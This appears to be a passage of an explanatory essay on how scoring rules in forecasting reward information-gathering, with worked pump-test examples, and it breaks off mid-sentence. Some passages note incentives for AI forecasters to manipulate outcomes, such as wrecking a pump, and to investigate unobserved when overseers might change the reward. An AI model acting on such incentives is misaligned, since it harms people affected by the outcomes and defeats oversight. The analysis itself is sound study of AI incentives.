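# Prediction rewards as a hidden incentive to acquire information and probe the world

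## Scoring rules, forecasters and three ways to raise a score

A prediction reward is any reward that depends on how accurate a prediction turns out to be. Forecasting tournaments use such rewards to rank people, and AI developers use them to train language models on questions about future events. Forecasters who can look things up, take measurements or run experiments usually predict more accurately when they do, so a reward that depends only on accuracy also indirectly rewards these activities. This is often welcome, as when a weather forecaster checks the instruments. AI safety researchers worry that a capable AI forecaster might investigate in ways that nobody asked for.

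Each forecast here is a probability, which for a yes-or-no event is a single number between 0 and 1. Suppose a forecaster must predict today whether a factory pump will fail this month, and believes the chance of failure is 0.3. At the end of the month, somebody has to set the forecaster's payment based on the forecast and whether the pump failed. Choosing how to do this takes some care, because neither outcome would show that 0.3 was a mistake.

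### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule is a formula that rewards a forecaster based on the reported probability and the outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the two, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the forecaster reports a 0.3 probability that the pump will fail, the score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it fails and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it keeps running. Lower is better, so using the Brier score as a reward means subtracting it from a constant. Subtracting it from one gives a reward of 0.51 if the pump fails and 0.91 if it runs.

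The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms and the same report, the score is ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if the pump fails and ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if it runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If the forecaster reports 0.01 and the pump fails, the Brier score is 0.98. A report of 0.001 would have scored 0.998, which is hardly any worse. The log scores for the same two reports are about −4.6 and −6.9, and a report of exactly zero scores minus infinity. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that, among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

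Scoring conventions vary, but the differences don't change which report is best. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, while Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat them as rewards. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, "runs" as well as "fails", which doubles the scores for a yes-or-no event.

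### What makes a rule strictly proper

A seemingly simpler rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their certainty. Under this rule, a forecast that gave 70% to the actual outcome scores 0.7. In Neyman's example, a weather forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. The forecaster can expect 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54 from an honest report, but 0.70 from claiming to be certain of sun. Similarly, the pump forecaster can expect 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from declaring a failure impossible.

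The comparison uses the expected score, meaning the average of the possible scores, each weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks it is. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief is the only way to maximise the expected score. The Brier score passes this test. Here is what a forecaster who believes in a 0.3 chance of failure can expect from several reports, when the reward is one minus the Brier score:

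| Reported chance of failure | Reward if the pump fails | Reward if it runs | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |

The honest report earns 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = 0.79, and nothing else in the table does as well. A little algebra covers the reports between the rows. If the forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, then

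expected reward = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)².

The report appears only in the last term, which is zero when *q* equals *p* and otherwise lowers the forecaster's expected score. The log score is also strictly proper. An honest report about the pump has an expected log score of −0.61, compared with −0.69 for a report of 0.5.

The word "strictly" excludes rules under which a dishonest forecast can score as well as an honest one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of the zero–one score, which depends only on whether the forecast fell on the correct side of one half. Under that rule, no report beats the pump forecaster's honest one, but 0.1 or 0.45 would do just as well, so the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

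Waghmare and Ziegel trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They credit the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

### Three ways to raise the score

An honest pump forecaster has an expected score of 0.79 out of a possible 1. The missing 0.21 is the term *p*(1 − *p*), which does not depend on the report *q*. To raise the expected score above 0.79, the forecaster has to change something other than the report.

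Better reporting helps a forecaster whose expected reward is below 0.79. Someone who believes 0.3 but says 0.5, perhaps to sound prudent, can raise the expected reward from 0.75 to 0.79 by saying 0.3 instead. No other report would raise it further.

The forecaster can raise the expected score further by learning more about the pump. Suppose an inspection could settle whether the pump will fail this month. The forecaster would then correctly report 1 or 0 and receive a reward of 1, so the inspection raises the expected reward by 0.21. An inspection is one source of what forecasting theorists call a signal, which is any observation that may change a belief, such as a test result, a document or a sensor reading. Most signals are less conclusive and raise the expected score by less, but Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, state the general result that under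 a strictly proper rule, extra information raises the expected score whenever it can change the forecast.

The forecaster could also change what happens to the pump. Replacing a worn seal might cut the chance of failure to 0.02, and a report of 0.02 would then earn an expected 0.98. Wrecking the pump and reporting 1 would earn slightly more, a score of 1, because the formula has no term for whether the factory is better off. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, describe the same choice for a content recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. It can get better at predicting its users, or change who its users are until they are easier to predict.

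Strict propriety concerns only which report earns the highest expected score for a forecaster with a given belief. It doesn't compare holding that belief with holding a better-informed one, and it assumes that the forecaster doesn't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes McCarthy's 1956 statement of this assumption, that neither the forecaster nor the payer "can influence the predicted event", and observes that most later work makes the same assumption, usually without stating it. Without it, even the guarantee of honesty can fail. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a prediction affects its own outcome, the report with the highest expected score generally differs from what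 the forecaster believes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) similarly concludes that strictly proper rules do not deter experts from manipulating the outcome.

McCarthy ruled out forecasters influencing the outcome, but not gathering information about it. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that his paper had dealt with two problems. The first was how to pay a weatherman so that he would give his actual probabilities. The second was how to pay him so that, when experiments came at some cost to himself, he would perform the ones his client would have chosen. McCarthy's answer was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather, so that better information would be worth as much to him as to the client. Neyman, who separates effort in forming a forecast from honesty in reporting it,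 names a 1989 paper by Osband as the first he knows of to treat scoring rules as a motive for seeking information. But if McCarthy's recollection is right, the idea is about as old as the theory of proper scoring rules.

Thinking harder about evidence already in hand fits awkwardly into this scheme. It can give a forecaster a better belief without any new observation. The definition of propriety also leaves this out, since it starts from whatever belief the forecaster ends up with. Like inspecting the pump, thinking harder takes effort and raises the score by improving the forecast, but it leaves the pump and everything around it untouched.

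### An incentive that nobody wrote into the reward

An instrumental incentive is a reason to do something only because it helps to obtain what is rewarded. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses "instrumental" in this sense for an agent that has reason to control some part of its surroundings, where the control is "a tool for achieving utility". The incentive to inspect the pump is also instrumental, since the forecaster need not be curious about pumps. Inspecting is worth 0.21 only because it improves the forecast, and it would be worth nothing if the factory stopped paying for forecasts.

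The incentive is hidden in the sense that nobody deliberately wrote it into the scoring rule. The formula "one minus the Brier score" takes only the report and the outcome as inputs and has no term for inspection. The incentive becomes visible only when one also considers what the forecaster can do besides report. It can still be openly acknowledged and wanted. Gneiting and Raftery say that scoring rules should encourage "careful assessments" as well as honesty, and a factory owner may be delighted that the forecaster went to look.

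Krueger and colleagues use the same word differently. They say an incentive is present when a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden when the learning system behaves as if the incentive were absent. It can become "revealed" if a change in the training method leads the system to learn the behaviour. This distinction is useful here because a forecaster may not act on an incentive that is present. It may never discover that the inspection is possible, or the inspection may take away more reward than it adds. If inspecting the pump adds 0.21 to the forecaster's reward but subtracts 0.25, the forecaster will leave the pump shut.

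If a forecaster can only report a probability, the reward cannot encourage it to gather information. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model with the log score as its reward, on questions whose answers came from later news. The model received a fixed set of text from before a cutoff date, reasoned about it and gave a probability. Its average Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179, and none of this improvement came from fetching new evidence, because the model could take no action except giving a probability. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents a search tool and required at least one web search before each forecast. The system stores the whole sequence of searches and results, waits about a day for the event to resolve, computes a reward from the final probability and the outcome, and then uses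 the sequence to update the model. The reward formula has no term for searching, but training can still strengthen a particular way of searching if good forecasts tend to follow from it. Han and colleagues want this to happen, because they hold that a forecasting agent must learn what information to seek.

The same scoring rule can be used to fit a model to fixed data or to reward an agent. To fit a model, a statistician adjusts its parameters to get the best average score over the records. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that with the log score this is the classical method of maximum likelihood. The records have already been collected, and changing the parameters cannot add to them, so fitting a model to ten years of pump failures does not reward inspecting a pump. An agent chooses actions based on what they lead to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a rough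 test, under which agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Suppose the factory welds the inspection hatch shut, so that trying to open it no longer provides any information. A forecaster that had been opening the hatch to improve its score would stop trying, given the chance to adapt, while the fitted model would keep producing the same probabilities from the same inputs.

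## Why every strictly proper score makes information valuable

Any strictly proper scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to report exactly what they believe, and also a reason to learn more. Both incentives follow from the shape of a single curve, which shows the score an honest forecaster expects at each belief they might hold.

### The expected score function

This curve is the expected score function, G. When the reward is one minus the Brier score, G(*p*) = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). It equals 1 when the forecaster is certain that the pump will run or certain that it will fail, and its lowest value is 0.75, at a belief of one half. At the pump forecaster's belief of 0.3, it equals 0.79. For the log score, G(*p*) = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), which is 0 at certainty in either direction and −0.69 at a belief of one half.

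Both curves are strictly convex, meaning that the straight line joining any two points on the curve lies above it everywhere in between. The central theorem about scoring rules is that a rule is strictly proper exactly when its G is strictly convex. The theorem covers what Gneiting and Raftery call regular rules, whose scores are finite, except that a forecaster may score minus infinity when something happens that they gave zero probability. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the result from McCarthy, who characterised proper rules for a finite list of outcomes in 1956, to the general version that Gneiting and Raftery published in 2007. The finite version is also named after the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote about it in 1971.

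One direction of the proof starts with a forecaster who always reports 0.3, whatever they believe. The reward is 0.51 if the pump fails and 0.91 if it runs, so a forecaster whose actual belief is *p* expects 0.51*p* + 0.91(1 − *p*), which is a straight line when plotted against *p*. The line meets G at *p* = 0.3, where the report is honest. It lies below G at every other belief because the rule is strictly proper, so reporting honestly has a higher expected reward than reporting 0.3. The same reasoning works for any other fixed report, so every point on G has a straight line that touches the curve there and stays below it everywhere else.

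A curve like that must be strictly convex. For example, the line for the report 0.3 passes below the points on G at beliefs of 0.05 and 0.66, so a straight line joining those points is above it at 0.3. The line for the report touches G there, so the joining line is also above the curve.

The other direction starts with any strictly convex curve and builds a scoring rule from it. Draw the tangent at the reported probability *q*. Its height at the right-hand edge, where *p* = 1, is the reward if the event happens, and its height at the left-hand edge is the reward if it doesn't. Writing G′ for the slope of the curve, Gneiting and Raftery give this as

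reward if the event happens = G(*q*) + (1 − *q*)G′(*q*)

reward if it doesn't = G(*q*) − *q*G′(*q*).

At 0.3 the Brier curve has a slope of −0.4, so the first reward is 0.79 − 0.28 = 0.51 and the second is 0.79 + 0.12 = 0.91, as before. A forecaster who reports their true probability expects a reward equal to the curve's height at that probability, which is higher than the tangent drawn at any other report they could make.

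The vertical gap between the curve and that tangent is called the Bregman divergence. For the Brier score, it is the squared difference between belief and report. Neyman points out that the gap is both the expected score a forecaster loses by reporting *q* while believing *p* and the expected score a forecaster gains from news that moves their belief from *q* to *p*.

### What a pump test is worth

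Suppose the pump forecaster can run a test that flags 90% of the pumps that will fail, but also 20% of the sound ones. Among 1,000 pumps like this one, 300 will fail and 700 will run. The test flags 270 of the failing pumps and 140 of the sound ones, so 270 of the 410 flagged pumps will fail, or 66%. Of the 590 pumps that pass, 30 will fail, or 5%. The forecaster's probability of failure will therefore move from 0.30 to 0.66 if the test flags the pump, or to 0.05 if the pump passes.

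The two new beliefs, weighted by the probability of each result, average 0.41 × 0.66 + 0.59 × 0.05 = 0.30, which is the old belief. The same is true of any signal the forecaster interprets correctly, because the test only sorts the same 1,000 pumps into groups. Before seeing the result, the forecaster can expect the test to spread the belief out, but not to raise or lower it on average.

Spreading out is what a strictly convex curve rewards. Jensen's inequality states that the average height of such a curve over several points is greater than its height at their average. With "prior" for the belief before the signal and "posterior" for the belief after it, this gives

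value of a signal = average of G(posterior) − G(prior),

which is positive whenever the signal can change the belief, and zero when it can't.

With the Brier reward, the forecaster expects 0.775 after a flag and 0.952 after a pass. The average is 0.879, against 0.79 without the test, so the test is worth about 0.089. A flag lowers the expected reward from 0.79 to 0.775 because it leaves the forecaster less certain. The flag is still useful, because a forecaster whose probability is now 0.66 would expect only 0.647 if they kept reporting 0.3.

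The test gives the wrong result for 170 of the 1,000 pumps (140 sound pumps that it flags and 30 failing ones that it passes), and the forecaster would have scored better on those by sticking with 0.3. The theorem is about the average score the forecaster expects before running the test.

Under the Brier score, the value of a signal is the expected fall in variance. The quantity *p*(1 − *p*), which the Brier reward subtracts from 1, is the variance of an outcome coded as 1 or 0, and it falls from 0.21 to an average of 0.121 after the test. Under the log score, G is minus the entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Entropy falls from 0.611 to an average of 0.382. The difference of 0.229 is the information gain in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, so the log score rewards an agent for each unit of information it acquires about the event.

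The zero–one score is a cruder reward that gives one point for correctly guessing "fails" or "runs". Without the test, the forecaster always guesses "runs" and is right 70% of the time. With the test, the forecaster guesses "fails" after a flag and "runs" otherwise, and is right 83% of the time, so the expected score rises by 0.13.

With a weaker test that flags 60% of failing pumps and 40% of sound ones, a flag raises the forecaster's probability of failure only to 0.39, and a pass lowers it to 0.22. Both are below one half, so the forecaster guesses "runs" either way.

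| Signal | Gain in Brier reward | Gain in log score | Gain in correct guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak test | 0.007 | 0.017 | 0 |
| Strong test | 0.089 | 0.229 | 0.13 |
| Conclusive inspection | 0.21 | 0.611 | 0.30 |

The three rewards use different units, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The weak test is worth a little under both strictly proper rules and nothing under the guessing reward.

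The incentive continues after the first test. Kong and Schoenebeck prove their version of the result for a forecaster who already has some information and is considering more. A second run of the strong test, if its errors are independent of the first run's, adds another 0.049 to the Brier reward. Further runs could bring the total gain close to 0.21 but never above it. Later gains can also be larger than earlier ones. For example, an encrypted maintenance log and its key may each be worth nothing until the forecaster has both.

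### Why no strictly proper rule can be indifferent to information

A strictly proper rule can't remove the incentive to seek information by rewarding honest forecasters equally whatever they know. The G of a rule that did this would be a horizontal line, and a strictly proper rule must have a strictly convex G.

This also follows without the curve. A forecaster who has run the test can always ignore the result and still report 0.3. But under a strictly proper score, a forecaster who now believes 0.66 expects to score better by reporting 0.66 than by reporting 0.3, so the test has value.

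Letting the expected reward vary with the forecaster's belief doesn't help. Information is worthless under any straight-line G, including a sloping one, but putting a straight line into Gneiting and Raftery's formulas makes the report cancel out (except possibly for reports of exactly 0 or 1). The forecaster then receives one fixed amount if the pump fails and another if it runs, whatever the forecast was, and so has no reason to investigate or to tell the truth.

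Rules between these extremes reward information in some places and not in others. The guessing reward has a V-shaped G with its point at one half. It rewards acquiring a signal that could move the belief across one half. It doesn't reward information that would leave the belief on the same side, or reporting one's exact belief. Wherever a rule distinguishes between two honest reports, it also rewards finding out which of them is right.

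The theorem shows that the incentive is positive, but not how large it is. Neyman notes that multiplying a strictly proper rule by any positive number leaves it strictly proper. Dividing the Brier reward by 1,000 would cut the value of the strong test to 0.000089. It would also cut the penalty for dishonesty by the same factor, so a forecaster with even a slight reason to distort the forecast might do so. Some designers want a stronger incentive instead, and choose the curve to reward effort as much as possible. Others try to flatten the reward by changing more than the scoring rule.

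### Good's theorem and the price of information

The scoring-rule result is a special case of an older argument about decisions. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each correctly describes what its own evidence supports. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the answer that the statistician I. J. Good gave in 1967. Good considered someone who can make a free observation before choosing an action. If they maximise expected utility, meaning the average of how good the results would be, observing first is never worse in expectation. It is strictly better unless one action would be best whatever they observed.

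In the proof, a person who observes before acting can pick the best action for each possible result, while a person who doesn't observe has to pick one action for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income. If it can choose a different tax regime for each US state, it will do at least as well as with one regime nationwide, because it could always choose the same one everywhere.

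A scoring rule turns forecasting into a decision of this kind, in which the available actions are the possible reports. In most decisions, a lot of free information is useless because it wouldn't change what anyone did. This is why the weak test adds nothing to the expected guessing reward. Under a strictly proper rule, every belief has its own best report, so any signal that can change the belief can also change the best report. Such a signal therefore raises the expected score, whereas Good's result guarantees only that free information won't lower it.

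Torsell describes several forerunners of Good's theorem, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a proof in Savage's 1954 book. Good answered the objection that his theorem covers only gathering new evidence, not using evidence already in hand. He replied that consulting one's own records is itself an observation. By that reasoning, the theorem covers a forecaster who rereads an old maintenance file, although it doesn't obviously cover one who only thinks harder about what the file says.

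In 1966 the decision analyst Ronald Howard used this comparison to put a price on information, defined as the most that a decision-maker should pay for it before deciding. No information can be worth more than perfect foresight, which he called clairvoyance. For the Brier-scored pump forecaster, that upper limit is 0.21. Howard contrasted his measure with information theory, which measures how much a message reduces uncertainty regardless of what is at stake. The two measures coincide under the log score because the reward is itself the logarithm of a probability.

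### When one signal is better under every rule

Different scoring rules can put different values on a signal, but some comparisons between signals come out the same under all of them. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it allows every pattern of expected losses that the other allows. Equivalently, every continuous convex function of the resulting beliefs has at least as high an average under the more informative experiment. G is such a function for every proper scoring rule discussed here, so the more informative experiment gives at least as high an expected score under each of them. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives another equivalent condition, due to DeGroot in 1962, that the more informative experiment lowers expected uncertainty at least as much as the other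 under every concave measure of uncertainty, such as variance or entropy.

Blackwell also proved that, for a choice between two hypotheses such as "fails" and "runs", one experiment is more informative than another exactly when its results, with added noise, could imitate the other's. Somebody with the strong pump test could imitate the weak one by announcing a flag 63% of the time after a real flag and 34% of the time after a pass. These announcements would flag 60% of failing pumps and 40% of sound ones, as the weak test does. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) extended a more general version of this equivalence to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

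Many pairs of tests can't be ranked like this. Suppose one test flags every failing pump and half the sound ones, and another flags only 30% of failing pumps and 5% of sound ones. Under the Brier reward, the first test is worth 0.048 and the second 0.025. Under the guessing reward, the first is worth nothing, since even a flagged pump will probably run, and the second is worth 0.055. The choice of scoring rule therefore affects which information a forecaster seeks and how much effort they put into getting it.

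### When information isn't worth having

All of this assumes that looking has no cost. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, define the incentive for effort as the expected score with the refined belief minus the expected score without it. When effort has a cost, the forecaster makes it only if this difference exceeds the cost. Only costs to the forecaster count. If testing the pump stops production for a day and the reward doesn't reflect the lost production, that loss doesn't discourage the test.

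Risk-averse people, for whom each extra point of reward is worth less than the last, may report probabilities that differ from their beliefs. They still maximise expected utility, so Good's theorem applies and free information can't lower that expected utility. The theorem fails for people who give extra weight to the worst outcomes, in a way that the philosopher Lara Buchak has defended as rational. Under one such weighting, a 50% chance of improving on the worst case counts as only 25%.

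Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, show that a forecaster like this may turn down free evidence even if the forecaster cares only about accuracy. In one of their examples, the forecaster holds a belief of 0.65, and the evidence would move it to 0.7 or 0.6. Because the Brier score doesn't elicit honest reports from such a forecaster, they offer an adjusted version that does, which divides the squared error by the larger of the reported probability and its complement. With that score and the weighting above, the forecaster assigns a value of −0.455 to staying ignorant and −0.470 to seeing the evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that, given a smoothness condition, some such case exists for every risk-avoiding attitude of this kind.

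These cases involve weak evidence. A forecaster with the same attitude would still accept an inspection that settled the question, because it guarantees a perfect score. Campbell-Moore and Salow also leave open whether it is rational to avoid risk in this way. They cite a 1997 proof by Graham Oddie that, for forecasters who weigh outcomes by their plain probabilities, gathering relevant evidence always raises expected accuracy under a strictly proper measure. A reward that averages scores over many questions also weighs outcomes by their plain probabilities.

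A more ordinary exception is a forecaster who doesn't trust themselves to use the result correctly. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, points out that Good's proof requires the agent to be certain of updating correctly. Someone who always updates correctly may still lack that certainty. Neth's example is Ann, who may bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias and can watch the first toss for free. Watching is worth a third of a dollar to her if she updates correctly, but if she overreacts, she will take a bet with an expected loss of two dollars. She should therefore decline to watch if she thinks the chance of overreacting is more than one in seven.

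The pump forecaster could be in the same position if they might mistake the weak test for the strong one. They would then report 0.66 after a flag or 0.05 after a pass, when the right answers are 0.39 and 0.22. Reading the weak test correctly raises the expected score by only 0.007, while a mix-up lowers it by an average of 0.049 compared with a correct reading. If the chance of a mix-up is above about 15%, the forecaster does better without the test. Neth thinks reasoning like this can explain why people sometimes refuse medical tests or avoid checking their investments every day, and notes in passing that AI agents can malfunction too. I expect this exception to shrink as forecasters get better at handling evidence, since it arises only when they expect to handle it badly.

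Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case, in which the forecaster makes no mistake but can't tell exactly what they have seen. An unmarked clock has a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions, and a glance narrows its position to three neighbouring ones. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the hand is at an odd number, and "odd" when it is at an even one. A forecaster who reports 0.5 for "odd" without looking earns a Brier reward of 0.75, while one who looks gives the true answer a probability of a third and earns 0.56.

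The two possible beliefs here, one third and two thirds, still average to one half. The derivation fails because it also assumes that an event believed to be two-thirds likely happens two-thirds of the time, and after this glance it never happens. Ahmed and Salow concede that other philosophers would describe the evidence differently, in ways that keep Good's theorem true.

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends Good's argument to people who learn nothing for certain and only shift their probabilities, so uncertain evidence alone doesn't undermine it. However, *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, such as someone who can only place the chance of failure between 0.2 and 0.4, at least under the plausible existing theories of how they should decide.

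Good's theorem also assumes that looking doesn't affect the events that matter. Suppose a pump has a 5% chance of failing, which gives an expected Brier reward of 0.953 without testing. The strong test involves taking the pump apart, which raises the chance of failure to 30%. The expected reward with the test is 0.879, so the test lowers the expected reward even though it is informative.

Looking can also leave someone worse off if other people notice. Suppose a car is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A sound one is worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to its owner, and a faulty one is worth nothing to either. If neither knows which it is, they can agree on $4,500 and both expect to gain. But if the buyer sees the owner having the car inspected, without seeing the result, the sale falls through. An owner who learned that the car was sound wouldn't sell it for $4,500, so the buyer would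 take an offer to sell at that price as a sign of a fault. The owner is left with a car worth $4,000 to them on average, $500 less than the sale would have brought, even though the inspection was free. If the inspection had been secret, the owner could have kept a sound car or sold a faulty one for $4,500, for an average of $6,250.

This exception usually doesn't arise for a forecaster rewarded by a fixed scoring rule, because there is no buyer to scare off. It can arise if whoever sets the reward might change the rule or withdraw the question on learning that the forecaster has been investigating, or if the people whose behaviour is being forecast might change their plans. Even in the car example, the information itself was valuable to the owner, and the loss came from being seen to get it, so a forecaster in that position has a reason to investigate unobserved.

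## How much investigation different scoring rules pay for

When each observation carries a penalty, a forecaster eventually stops investigating, even though another observation would still raise the expected score. The first run of the weak pump test adds 0.007 to the expected Brier reward. How many more runs are worthwhile depends on the penalty for each run, measured in the same units as the reward, and on the shape of the scoring rule.

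### When to stop testing

Suppose the forecaster must book all the tests in advance, and their errors are independent. Under the Brier reward, the first test adds 0.0071 to the expected reward, the second 0.0068, the third 0.0065, the fourth 0.0062 and the fifth 0.0059. If each test costs 0.006, the forecaster books four. If each costs 0.003, the forecaster books 22, because the twenty-second still adds 0.0031 and the twenty-third adds slightly less than 0.003. Doubling the reward would have the same effect on the number of tests booked as halving the cost.

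A forecaster who sees each result before ordering another test can do better, because tests are worth more at some beliefs than at others. A weak test adds 0.010 at a belief of 0.5, but only 0.0048 at 0.22. The obvious policy is to continue while the next test adds more than it costs. If each test costs 0.006, the forecaster stops if the first pump test is a pass, which lowers the belief to 0.22. After a flag, the forecaster continues until the belief falls to 0.22 or reaches 0.76.

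That policy stops too early. After a pass, one more test might produce a flag and bring the belief back to 0.30, where testing is worthwhile again. A forecaster who allows for this keeps testing until the belief falls to 0.16 or rises to 0.88, and runs more than twice as many tests on average.

| How the forecaster decides | Tests at a cost of 0.006 | Tests at a cost of 0.003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
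| Books a fixed number in advance | 4 | 22 |
| Continues while the next test alone is worth its cost | 4.3 on average | 10.6 on average |
| Also considers what the next test could lead to | 10.6 on average | 27.2 on average |

A forecaster who looks ahead can find it worthwhile to start testing even when the first test alone isn't worth its cost. At 0.008 per test, a forecaster who stops when their belief reaches 0.22 or 0.76 expects to gain 0.036 in reward and spend 0.034 on tests. At 0.01 per test, no plan is worthwhile, because a weak test adds at most 0.01 to the expected reward at any belief.

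### Why the bend in the curve matters

Rules differ in where their expected score function G bends, and by how much. For a weak signal, which moves the belief only a little way up or down, what matters is the bend at the current belief:

value of a weak signal ≈ ½ × G″(*p*) × average squared change in belief,

where G″(*p*), the second derivative, measures how sharply the curve bends at the current belief. The Brier reward has a G″ of 2 everywhere, so the value of a signal is exactly the average squared change.

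The Brier curve looks like a shallow bowl that bends by the same amount everywhere. A V-shaped curve, made of two straight lines, bends only at its point. If a forecaster starts at that point and a signal moves the belief a small distance in either direction, the V rises in proportion to the distance, while the bowl rises in proportion to the square of the distance. A signal half as strong is therefore worth half as much under the V and a quarter as much under the bowl.

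Li and colleagues study a forecaster who makes a single yes-or-no choice about whether to investigate. They show that, among proper scoring rules whose payments always lie between 0 and 1, a V-shaped rule with its point at the forecaster's initial belief gives the strongest incentive to investigate. Without some limit on payments, the designer could strengthen the incentive indefinitely by multiplying them.

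Under this rule, the forecaster in effect says whether the pump's chance of failure is above or below 0.3. The forecaster receives 1 for saying "above" if the pump fails, 0.43 for saying "below" if it runs, and nothing otherwise. Someone who has learned nothing expects 0.30 from either answer, so neither is a better default.

| Signal | Gain in Brier reward | Gain under the V with its point at 0.3 |
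| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak test | 0.007 | 0.060 |
| Strong test | 0.089 | 0.210 |
| Conclusive inspection | 0.210 | 0.300 |

The weak test is worth more than eight times as much under the V as under the Brier reward. This depends on where the V has its point. The guessing reward is also a V, but its point is at one half, which makes the same test worthless.

The designer needs to know only the initial belief, not how accurate the tests are. But this V, like the guessing reward, doesn't reward an exact report. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule fixes this while barely weakening the incentive.

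If the designer doesn't know the initial belief either, the Brier reward is a reasonable choice. When the best V would make investigating worth *c*, the Brier reward makes it worth at least *c*². That can be a small fraction of *c*, but Li and colleagues prove that no single rule can guarantee more than 32*c*² across all cases with the same *c*.

The problem arose in classrooms where students grade each other's work and the usual scoring rules had failed to make them grade carefully. Suppose a rubric has *n* elements, and careful reading reveals the correct mark on each with probability 1/*n*. If the teacher averages a separate score for each element, the incentive to read carefully shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. If the student can instead choose, after reading, which element will count, the incentive stays roughly the same however long the rubric is.

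The incentive to investigate depends heavily on how payments are limited. Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, require only that an honest forecaster's expected payment lie between 0 and 1 at every belief, so individual payments can fall outside that range. When the designer knows what the signal can reveal, the best curve is again a V with its point at the initial belief, but it is steeper and makes the weak pump test worth 0.20 instead of 0.06. This requires that the designer be able to collect money from the forecaster, who would owe 2.33 after saying "below 0.3" about a pump that then failed.

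### Many cheap samples

Forecasters often choose both whether to investigate and how much. In Osband's 1989 model, the forecaster can reduce the variance of an estimate, and Li and colleagues report that under his constraints the best rule is quadratic, like the Brier score. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, Liu and Saona (2026) add that each unit of precision costs Osband's forecaster the same amount.

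Neyman, with George Noarov and Matt Weinberg, studies a forecaster who must state the chance that a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin's bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The forecaster can flip the coin as often as they like today, at a cost of *c* per flip. Neyman compares this to weather forecasting, where forecasters run five to 100 simulations from slightly different starting conditions. Each simulation takes about the same computing time, and the share that produce rain gives a rough probability of rain.

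After *n* flips, another flip moves the forecaster's belief by an amount proportional to 1/*n*, and the average squared change is about *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*². Multiplying by half the bend gives

value of the next flip ≈ *p*(1 − *p*)G″(*p*) / 2*n*².

The forecaster stops when this falls to *c*, which happens after roughly

*n* ≈ √(*p*(1 − *p*)G″(*p*) / 2*c*)

flips. Looking further ahead makes little difference when flips are cheap, unlike in the pump example. Neyman proves that the difference becomes negligible as the cost approaches zero.

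The typical error is proportional to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many flips. The number of flips the forecaster makes grows with the square root of the reward, so the designer has to multiply the reward by sixteen to get four times as many.

To compare the rules fairly, Neyman scales each one so that a forecaster who never flips expects a score of 0, and one who knows the coin's bias exactly expects 1 on average across all possible coins. If each flip costs 0.0001, the formula gives about 173 flips of a fair coin under the Brier score and 161 under the log score. For a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, it gives about 75 under the Brier score and still 161 under the log score. The log score's number stays the same because its G″ is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which exactly offsets the smaller amount each flip reveals about a lopsided coin.

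To rank the rules, Neyman derives what the thesis calls an incentivization index:

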